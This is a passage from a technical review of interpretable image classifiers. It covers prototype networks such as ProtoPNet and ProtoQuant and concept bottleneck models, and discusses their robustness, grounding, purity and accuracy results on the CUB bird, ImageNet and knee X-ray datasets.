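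Such noise doesn't arise by accident, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to similar attacks. The second experiment is more worrying because the problem it shows could occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when a hospital or museum collects images from several sources. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice. ProtoPNets trained on these data were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs with the same compression pattern, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the original test photographs.

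The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the compressed half. Assuming both halves were otherwise about equally easy, the networks recognised only 10% to 20% of the compressed species once the traces were gone. They had learned to use compression as evidence of species, as an opaque network probably would have too. A readable model should reveal such a mistake, but ProtoPNet's explanations showed matching heads and wings. When the traces disappeared, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the heads and wings looked the same. This is a failure of grounding, because a "head" score depended on something other than the head.

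### Checking parts automatically

Neither experiment measures how often the matches are wrong on unaltered images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) could measure this with *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 invented species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on the same neutral body. Because software draws the images, researchers know exactly which pixels belong to each part.

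Hesse and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on 50,000 of these images and examined 1,000 patches that it had matched to prototypes. A match passed if the patch and its prototype both overlapped at least one of the same parts, such as the beak. Only 510 passed. Of the 1,000 patches, 26.3% overlapped none of the five parts, and 18.5% covered four or five of them, which is nearly the whole bird.

The test is lenient, because a patch that covers the whole bird passes regardless of what its prototype shows, and two beaks count as a match even if they look nothing alike. However, the test used drawn birds, and a network may learn more clearly defined parts from photographs. It is also unclear from this result whether the network was comparing unrelated things, or was comparing sensible things and the rectangles were in the wrong place.

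*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes versions of *ProtoViT*, a prototype network with a transformer backbone, that classify birds by their similarity to pieces of car photographs. One prototype seems to match orange paint with orange feathers. The paper concludes that such a network only "looks like" an interpretable one, because a reader has to decide what each match means even when the prototypes show birds.

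### More than the rectangle shows

Part of the trouble is that the receptive field extends far beyond the rectangle. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the backbones used for prototype networks, every position in the final grid can depend on every pixel of the photograph. They found that VGG-19 has the smallest average field of the original backbones, and even that field covers about 70% of the image. The prototype has the same problem, since its picture may show a head while the stored numbers can also contain information about the branch, the sky and the rest of the bird.

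A large receptive field means that distant pixels can affect the similarity, but not how much they do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they took the strongest prototype, drew a rectangle around the top 10% of its map, and searched for changes outside the rectangle that would lower the similarity. If the explanation were accurate, such changes would have no effect. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field, the similarity fell by only 7.0%. Most of the similarity therefore survives even a deliberate attack, but pixels outside the rectangle can still change some classifications.

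Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem with little extra computation. During training, they covered random rectangles of the photographs with grey or noise, so that the network couldn't rely on distant surroundings. This alone cut the loss of similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. They then added a penalty for changes in a prototype's map when everything outside its rectangle was blacked out. At the strongest setting, the combination cut the loss of similarity to 1.7%, with an accuracy of 76.5%, but the penalty made training about 40% slower.

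Carmichael and colleagues used a stricter solution, similar to BagNet's. They cut the backbone off at an earlier layer, where the fields are smaller, and marked the actual field on the photograph instead of an enlarged 7-by-7 map. On uncropped CUB photographs, a network whose average field covers 9.7% of the image, roughly 70 by 70 pixels, was right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.8% with fields that cover 52.5% of the image, and to 81.8% with fields that cover all of it. Guaranteeing that a prototype shows only a small part of the bird therefore lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, though the 9.7% version still roughly matches the best single ProtoPNet on whole photographs.

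Smaller receptive fields can make the rectangle mark the relevant pixels more accurately, but they can't make the network judge similarity as people do. JPEG traces are also present inside the rectangle, as is the noise that makes the network treat a stomach as a head. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to counter the noise with adversarial training, in which the network learns from photographs that already contain such attacks. With ResNet-18, the share of photographs in which a prototype could be moved fell from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. With ResNet-34, the share fell from 93.0% to 27.0% and accuracy from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few people would accept losing about 20 points of accuracy for an explanation that an attacker can still distort in more than a quarter of photographs.

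Compression is easier to deal with. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training photographs regardless of species, accuracy was between 74% and 78% with or without compression traces, and the similarities changed much less. But people would only think to do this if they already suspected compression was a problem, and nothing in ProtoPNet's explanations would lead them to suspect it.

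### What a single patch stands for

Even a correctly placed patch can be hard to interpret. A picture of a white pelican's beak might stand for its orange colour, its long shape, or the white neck beside it. Nauta and colleagues measured how much different properties matter by slightly altering the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of photographs, one property at a time. The importance of a property is s − s′, where s is the similarity of the original photograph to a prototype and s′ is that of the altered one.

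One prototype showed a webbed red foot. A person would probably take it to mean "webbed", but hue mattered far more than shape, and the photographs of other species that matched it strongly also showed red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but it also matched birds with black eyes because the match depended on the pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. The importance scores help correct these misreadings of the original explanation, but they are a post hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

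Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, change the model instead, so that each prototype has several pictures. Each prototype is a ball in the latent space. Outside the ball, similarity depends on the distance to the centre, as in ProtoPNet. Inside, similarity is constant, so the model treats all training patches in the ball as equally good examples. Software can show them all, and projection is no longer necessary. Training keeps the balls small and encourages each to contain several patches, and the researchers remove any empty balls afterwards.

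The change barely affects accuracy. With DenseNet-161, the new version scored 80.7% and ProtoPNet 80.1%, and with VGG-19 they scored 77.9% and 78.0%. Showing several pictures can also make it clearer what a prototype stands for. The pictures for one ball share a grey head above a pale breast, and some of the throats are grey. ProtoPNet's single picture for the corresponding prototype shows a male ruby-throated hummingbird, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the prototype stands for the red throat. Even with several pictures, the reader still has to work out what they have in common, and all of them could share something that nobody notices, such as compression artifacts.

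*LucidPPN* goes further by separating colour from shape and texture before the comparison. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) built it from two networks. One receives a grey version of the photograph, so it can use shape and texture but not colour. The other receives a colour version shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, which prevents it from using shape. For each part of each species, such as a cardinal's head, both networks produce a map of scores between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the two maps. If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and a reader can see from the two scores that colour caused the poor match.

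Pach and colleagues tested the separation by shifting the hues of the CUB test photographs without changing their brightness. The accuracy of PIP-Net, another prototype network, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, while LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's grey network, whose input is unaffected by the shift, stayed at 80.3%. Colour therefore adds less than two points to LucidPPN's accuracy on birds. PIP-Net depends on colour heavily, but users can't tell this from its pictures.

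On unaltered photographs, LucidPPN averaged 81.5% across several training runs, about three points below PIP-Net. It also lacks one of ProtoPNet's main features, prototypes that are stored pieces of real photographs. Each LucidPPN prototype is an output of the network, which Pach and colleagues illustrate with the highest-scoring training patches. The grey network still mixes shape and texture, so a reader who sees a high score for a wing can't tell whether it came from the outline or the pattern of the feathers.

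## ProtoQuant and the attempt to carry prototypes to ImageNet

Most prototype networks classify birds, and the papers introducing them usually add only car models or dog breeds. All classes in each of these datasets share the same few parts, but ImageNet's 1,000 categories range from daisies to school buses. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) noted in *InfoDisent* that earlier prototype networks did poorly on ImageNet, so the papers on those networks lacked results for it.

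### Obstacles to larger datasets

With ten prototypes per class, as on CUB, ProtoPNet would need 10,000 prototypes for ImageNet and ten million weights in the final vote.

ProtoPNet also retrains its backbone together with the prototypes, so the latent space keeps shifting while it learns the prototypes. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, call this the "moving target" problem and blame it for the long, delicate training procedures of most prototype networks. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that when the backbone and prototypes change at once, nobody can tell how much of a result comes from each.

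Prototypes can also collapse, meaning that several prototypes of one class match the same region. An explanation for a sparrow might then list ten matches that all point to its head. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in classifier training, in which the features of all images in a class move towards their average, μ. Training pulls the prototypes towards the features, so all ten prototypes also approach μ and become identical in the limit.

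Real networks must stop well short of this limit, because if every position in every photograph of a species had the same features, the sky would match a "beak" prototype as well as the beak does. Jia and colleagues don't measure how close the features come to their average, so their derivation explains why training pushes prototypes together but not how close together they end up.

To fix this, they keep the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another in the latent space. Mathematicians call the set of such arrangements a Stiefel manifold. Without this rule, accuracy on CUB fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. But prototypes at right angles can still point to the same place in a photograph. Suppose one position has the features (3, 4) and the two prototypes lie along the axes. The model scores a match by its squared projection, so this position scores 9 for one prototype and 16 for the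 other. If no other position scores higher for either prototype, both point to it. Jia and colleagues therefore add a penalty for overlapping heat maps.

Carretero and colleagues measured this kind of collapse in OPAL, which gives each class five fixed axes at right angles and trains the backbone to align its output with them. Their measure is 0% if all five prototypes peak at different positions and 100% if they all peak at the same one. With the fixed axes alone, average collapse was between 72% and 94% on five datasets. When a softmax also made the prototypes compete for each position, it fell below 5% on every dataset. OPAL's axes are at right angles only in its output, so this doesn't test Jia and colleagues' model directly, but it suggests that right angles alone don't prevent collapse.

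### A codebook for a frozen backbone

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) takes an already trained network and replaces its last step with a readable one. It leaves the backbone unchanged, so the features don't shift while the prototypes are learned.

The first of two training stages builds a codebook, a list of points in the latent space, called codes, that serve as prototypes shared by all classes. As a rule of thumb, there are ten times as many codes as classes. For each position in each training image, the software finds the code whose direction is closest to that of the position's features and moves the code a little towards them. Like clustering, this stage uses no class labels, and each code ends up near the average of the features assigned to it.

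The second stage learns how much each code counts for each class. For an image with features z at position (i, j), the model computes

p_ij(m) = exp(cos(z_ij, c_m)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(z_ij, c_k)/τ)

s_m = the largest p_ij(m) at any position

score for class c = Σₘ W_cm · s_m, with every W_cm ≥ 0

Here c_m is code number m, and τ controls how sharply the codes compete for a position. With τ = 0.1 and three codes whose cosines are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the values of p are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. (The printed formula multiplies by τ instead of dividing, which would give 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Only division fits the paper's statement that smaller values of τ sharpen the competition.) If "daisy" has a weight of 3 for the first code, and 0.88 is that code's highest value in the image, the code adds 2.64 to the score for "daisy". No weight is negative, so a code can never lower a class's score.

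Janusz and colleagues say that ProtoQuant's codes are grounded in the training data. This link is weaker than in ProtoPNet, which projects each prototype onto a single real patch. A ProtoQuant code is closer to an average, and the software illustrates it with the nearest training patches. Grounding in this sense also doesn't ensure that a score depends on the evidence a person would use.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

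InfoDisent also keeps the backbone frozen. It rotates the latent space so that each axis can serve as a prototype, and keeps only the strongest positive and negative response on each axis. The table compares both methods with the original networks, using the percentages Janusz and colleagues report.

| Backbone | Ordinary network | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 67.80 | 77.86 |
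| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.80 | 82.87 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 80.70 | 79.20 | 80.13 |

ProtoQuant loses between 0.6 and 3.0 points of accuracy. The transformer's loss is slightly understated because it is measured against a network the researchers had already modified, and the original network scored 81.07%. ProtoQuant has a large advantage over InfoDisent only on ResNet-50. On ConvNeXt-Large, the difference of 0.07 points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

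Prototypes can therefore work on ImageNet, although much of the accuracy comes from the backbones, which had already learned to separate these categories. Converting an equally accurate ResNet-50 into a B-cos network gave a similar result, 77.3%. None of the backbones in the table is among the strongest opaque networks. Google's CoCa reached 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022, eight points above ProtoQuant's best score.

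OPAL retrains its backbone and still comes close to its baseline on ImageNet, with 76.1% accuracy against 76.7%. But that baseline is weak, since the same network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, normally reaches about 82%. OPAL's baseline on CUB, a dataset of bird images, is also weak. Carretero and colleagues report 85.6% for OPAL and 84.2% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, but Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny and 87.6% from ProtoQuant. The claim that OPAL beats opaque networks may therefore depend on how well the researchers trained those networks.

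### The price of a short explanation

In ProtoQuant, any code can contribute to any class. With 3,000 codes and a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the model classifies 87.76% of CUB photographs correctly, but an explanation can have up to 3,000 terms, which is more than anyone would read. Janusz and colleagues therefore tested the model with only the highest-weighted codes kept for each species.

| Codes kept per species | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after finetuning |
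|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76% | |
| 50 | 85.12% | |
| 20 | 77.48% | |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |

Someone who reads only the ten strongest codes for a species misses evidence that the full model needs to classify about one photograph in five correctly. Finetuning recovers almost all of the lost accuracy, so ten codes per species can be enough. However, finetuning also adjusts the codes, this time using the species labels, and can move them away from the patches they used to summarise. The paper doesn't report separately how well the finetuned codes match recognisable parts.

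Other prototype networks have the same difficulty. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) counted how many prototypes score at least a tenth as high as the strongest one in a typical bird photograph. The count was 1,348 for ProtoPNet and 68 for PIP-Net.

Codebook size hardly affects ProtoQuant's accuracy on CUB, which is 86.0% with 500 codes and 87.4% with 128,000. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs with 49 positions each, so a code covers nearly 600 positions on average in the small codebook and about two in the large one. A code that covers 600 positions might be a general concept, but one that covers two is closer to a memory of particular photographs, so accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of code the model has learned.

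### What happens when the surroundings change

The test in which Sacha and colleagues altered only the pixels outside a prototype's rectangle is called the Spatial Misalignment Benchmark. It reports four numbers:

- the relative fall in similarity, (s − s′)/s
- the shift of the rectangle, which is 1 minus the area shared by the old and new rectangles divided by the area they cover together
- the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one
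- the loss of accuracy.

If two rectangles of equal size overlap by half, for example, the shift is 67%. Janusz and colleagues report these results for CUB:

| Model | Fall in similarity | Shift of rectangle | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
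| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, small transformer | 0.07% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2% | 84.9% |

ProtoQuant's accuracy is much more stable than ProtoPNet's, though its newer backbones may account for some of the improvement. The fall in similarity is harder to compare, because ProtoQuant's scores come from a softmax and can't exceed 1. Suppose the softmax covers only two codes, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.2. If the first cosine falls to 0.8, a drop of 11%, the score only falls from 0.999 to 0.998. A small fall in the score can therefore accompany a larger change in the features. A stable similarity also doesn't guarantee a stable answer, since InfoDisent's accuracy drops by 16 points while its similarity hardly changes.

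The rectangle still shifts by 20% in the transformer version of ProtoQuant, nearly as much as in ProtoPNet. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods for drawing the region. They may be right, but a person looking at the explanation still sees the shifted rectangle.

In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) use a segmentation model to cut the photograph into pieces. The backbone processes each piece separately, so a prototype can't depend on anything outside its piece. ProtoMask classified 73.0% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet that they trained under similar conditions. But accuracy depends heavily on the segmentation, and was only 60.1% with a different segmentation model.

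### Whether a prototype stands for one part

A prototype can be stable and still match a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next. Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches the same body part, using the 15 parts marked in CUB. As *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) explains, purity is the share of the ten patches most similar to the prototype that contain the most common part. If seven of the ten patches contain a beak and no other part appears more often, the purity is 0.7.

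ProtoQuant's average purity is 0.47, so even the most common part is missing from more than half of a typical code's closest patches. ProtoPNet scores 0.46 on the test photographs. PIP-Net scores 0.93. It trains its backbone to assign two altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype, and it uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 positions. When Janusz and colleagues gave PIP-Net the usual 7-by-7 grid and retrained only the last stage of its backbone, its purity fell to 0.34. High purity therefore seems to require small patches and a backbone trained for the purpose, whereas ProtoQuant keeps its backbone frozen. Carretero and colleagues object to frozen backbones in general because the prototypes can be no better than the features the network has already learned.

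Even PIP-Net's purity score may be misleadingly high, because purity considers only a prototype's ten best matches. Schlinge and colleagues looked at the whole test set and found that prototypes in ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third network usually covered several parts. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others but much worse than its purity suggests. Their versions of the networks used the coarse grid and were less accurate than the originals, which may explain some of the difference. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also reports that users often find PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning.

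A related measure, consistency, checks whether a prototype marks the same part in different test photographs of its class. OPAL scores 50.5 out of 100 and LucidPPN 71.2, though LucidPPN used a separate network to find parts. Jia and colleagues report 76.8 for their own model, but these scores are hard to compare between papers. ProtoPNet, for example, scores 28.3 in Carretero and colleagues' comparison and 56.0 in that of Jia and colleagues, who used larger images and a backbone already trained on iNaturalist.

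Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, and one of them shows that accuracy depends little on what the prototypes mean. When Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax and the max pooling from OPAL, accuracy on birds fell by only 0.6 points, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. A field that selects its models mainly by accuracy can therefore improve accuracy without making the prototypes more meaningful. Between ProtoPNet and ProtoQuant, the best accuracy of a single model on CUB rose from about 80% to almost 88%, while purity went from 0.46 to 0.47. On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy is now a few points at most, but its photographs have no part labels, so Janusz and colleagues could measure purity only on birds.

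## Concept bottleneck models on knee X-rays and birds

People name a prototype only after training, by looking at the matching patches and deciding what they have in common. For a concept bottleneck model, they choose the concepts in advance and label the training images with them, and the model learns to predict those labels. Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by showing how to turn an ordinary network into such a model, often with little loss of accuracy.

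### Two parts and three ways to train them

The model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g is the concept predictor (called h earlier) and f is the label predictor (called g earlier). Koh and colleagues resize one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pushes each unit towards the human label for its concept. The layer is a bottleneck because the label predictor receives only these units' outputs. Once trained, the model doesn't need human concept labels for new images.

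Let c stand for the concept labels, L_Y for the error in the final label, and L_C for the error in the concept scores, added up over all concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three kinds of training:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its output by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
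- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c).

Suppose a crow has black wings and g gives "black wings" a score of 0.7. In independent training, f learns from the human label, 1, and receives scores like 0.7 only when the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from the 0.7 and can adapt to g's typical errors. Joint training can also change g's score if that helps identify the crow.

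The number λ sets how much concept error counts relative to label error in the total training loss. A change that lowers the label error by 0.05 but raises the concept error by 1 reduces the total loss when λ is 0.01 and increases it when λ is 1. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

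### Results on knees and birds

The X-ray task has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point shows one knee at one visit. The model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale that the researchers reduced to four grades, from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) in different parts of the knee. Radiologists judged these signs in each image, and they use the same signs to decide the grade.

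The bird task uses 112 yes-or-no attributes from the CUB dataset, such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowd worker made each original annotation, and workers might disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph of a species the majority label for that species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", they applied that label to all of them.

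| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays, the best bottleneck models have about 5% less error than the ordinary network. On birds, the jointly trained model is 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two training methods produce models that are more than 6 points less accurate. The joint model's accuracy of 80.1% is about the same as that of the best single ProtoPNet, which needed photographs cropped to the bird but no attribute labels.

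The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, but a program that always answered "no" would get just 10% or so wrong, because only about one attribute in ten applies to a given bird. On the F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers, the bottleneck models reached 0.92. Koh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the internal features of an ordinary network. These reached only 0.77, which shows that training with concept labels makes the concepts easier to recover.

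They offer a partial explanation for the good X-ray result. In a simplified case where all relationships are linear, they compare how far the independent bottleneck and the ordinary model are from the lowest possible error. With a lot of training data, the ratio of the two gaps is at most

(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of noise in the labels and the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, so the bottleneck's gap is at most a tenth as large. A few reliable concepts can thus make learning easier. On the X-rays, the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. However, the derivation assumes that the concepts are complete.

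The knee labels may also make the concepts seem more predictive of the grade than they are. Radiologists assessed eight of the ten concepts only in patients who had at least one knee at grade 2 or higher on the original scale at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so those zeros partly depend on the grade that the model has to predict. The bird labels depend even more on the species that the model has to predict, since all photographs of a species share the same 112 values.

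In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, such as a forest path, and in a different kind at test time. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misidentified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute is less closely tied to one background than a species is. But the bottleneck models' concept error was about 7%, roughly twice as high as on the original photographs, so the background probably affected the concept scores too.

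### Correcting a concept by hand

Because f receives only the concept scores, a person can overwrite a score and let f compute the label again. Suppose a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image. With a linear f and invented numbers, the correction looks like this:

| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
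| Baseline | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sclerosis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted grade | | | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The prediction changes by the weight times the correction, 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1.0. But a correct intervention can make the prediction worse. If the narrowing score should have been 2.0, the grade with both concepts right would be 1.4. The two mistakes had partly cancelled out, so the original prediction was only 0.4 too high, while the prediction after the correction is 0.6 too low.

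In this example, the other scores don't change. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a version that keeps the corrected values fixed and resamples the remaining concepts based on them.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its f had learned from human labels. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

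The main X-ray models used a small neural network for f instead of a weighted sum, so even their second part was less readable than the table above. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a linear f, accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

On birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only if the part was visible. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, but they chose the groups at random and many were probably irrelevant. Corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which was the most accurate of the three without corrections and had concept scores at least as accurate as the others'. One possible reason is that the joint model's f receives unbounded scores, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes". The researchers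 used a score near the top of the range seen in training. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the one that passed on unbounded scores.

All of these results assume an expert who never makes a mistake, and the bird results also assume that all members of a species look alike.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

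The design assumes that the concepts are complete, meaning that the label depends on the image only through them (y ⊥ x | c). If the concepts leave out information about the label, that information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the concept scores, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models.

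Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a task that shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its concepts are incomplete. They sorted CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, but gave the models only six of the eight as concepts. A model that got all six right would still have four classes to choose from. If the two missing attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the others, its best guess would be right a quarter of the time.

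*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. In the paper's experiments, removing concepts from CUB lowers the performance of independently trained models more than that of models whose training allows more leakage.

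A simple solution is to let f use information from the image beyond the concept scores. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls such designs concept sidechannel models. But if a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concept scores, the side channel may still encode it. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, a hybrid model with extra unnamed units was accurate but hardly responded to interventions.

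Concept embedding models are their attempt to avoid this problem. Instead of one number, the model computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for when the concept is present (ĉ⁺) and one for when it is absent (ĉ⁻). It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

ĉ = p · ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) · ĉ⁻

In the image experiments, each list has 16 numbers. Here is an example with two, where ĉ⁺ = (0.9, 0.2), ĉ⁻ = (0.1, 0.7) and p = 0.1. The mixture is (0.18, 0.65). If an expert says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (0.9, 0.2). To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

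Concept embedding models were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better. On CelebA, they beat a network of the same size trained without concepts by about 5%. They also responded well to interventions and tolerated a few wrong ones. But any information the model has about the two missing CelebA attributes, beyond what the six concepts imply, must come from something else in the lists. A person sees only "present, 90%" for a concept, while the label predictor receives 16 numbers that depend on the image.

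In one of the researchers' own tests, the lists of numbers for "white wings" grouped white-winged birds of the same type together. In another, they trained a model on 28 of the CUB concepts and used its lists to predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. They take this as evidence that the lists are interpretable. Some of the accuracy must reflect real links between attributes, but it is also what one would expect if the lists contained information beyond the concepts they are named for. In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this kind of leakage is often necessary, and that it is harmless if the model still predicts well when an expert supplies all the concepts.

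### Readable concepts from an opaque network

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that the second part of a concept bottleneck model solves a tabular problem. If f is linear, a person can read that part like the disease-risk table. But the opaque backbone computes the values in the columns, and *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that the step from image to concept remains unexplained. A reader can see how a bone-spur score of 2.0 affects the prediction, but not why the model gave that score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) also argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit can predict a concept correctly and still encode other information.

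Defenders reply that users need to understand the concepts, not the pixels, which Knab and colleagues call "selective interpretability". A radiologist couldn't explain pixel by pixel how she recognises a bone spur either, and she can check the model's score by looking at the X-ray. This is reasonable when the user can judge the concepts more easily than the label. But a score that is right for this image may still not be grounded, and checking it against the X-ray doesn't show whether it is.

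Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether readable concepts help people make decisions. They asked 705 people to judge ten items each, either deciding whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, or deciding which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw six concepts, and some could change those concepts. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten.

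| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On sparrows, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than those who worked alone, but their lead over people who saw only the answer could be due to chance. Those who could edit the concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones but only 5% of the right ones. Thirty of these 86 people never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answer, though people who choose to edit may also be more motivated.

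The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are more subjective, and editing them didn't improve accuracy. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. These results give the defenders' reply some support, but the conditions were favourable because there were only six concepts and two possible answers, and all six features were clearly visible in the sparrow photographs.

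### The field in 2026

Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers it covers use only images. The other input categories are text, tables, time series and video, with none for sound. User studies are rare, and they often test whether the concept names make sense rather than whether the explanations help people make decisions.

There is also no standard benchmark that covers concept quality and grounding as well as accuracy. Many papers use CUB, whose annotations are biased and whose task is fairly simple, according to the survey. Papers often report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favours long lists that are harder to read.

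The cost of labels limits what researchers can test. In CUB alone, the 312 original attributes for each photograph make about 3.7 million yes-or-no entries, and medical images need experts to label them. Koh and colleagues suggest that labeling can be worthwhile when new images are even harder to obtain, since a doctor who is already looking at an X-ray can add a few labels with little extra work. Many newer models avoid human concept labels by using language models or discovering concepts in the data.

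## Where bottleneck accuracy on birds comes from

Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck model correctly identified 80% of the birds in CUB, though its label predictor received only 112 attribute scores. Each score is a number with many decimal places from an opaque backbone, and in 2021 two groups showed that such numbers can encode far more information than the attribute they are named for. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the attributes alone are enough to identify the birds.

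### Early warnings

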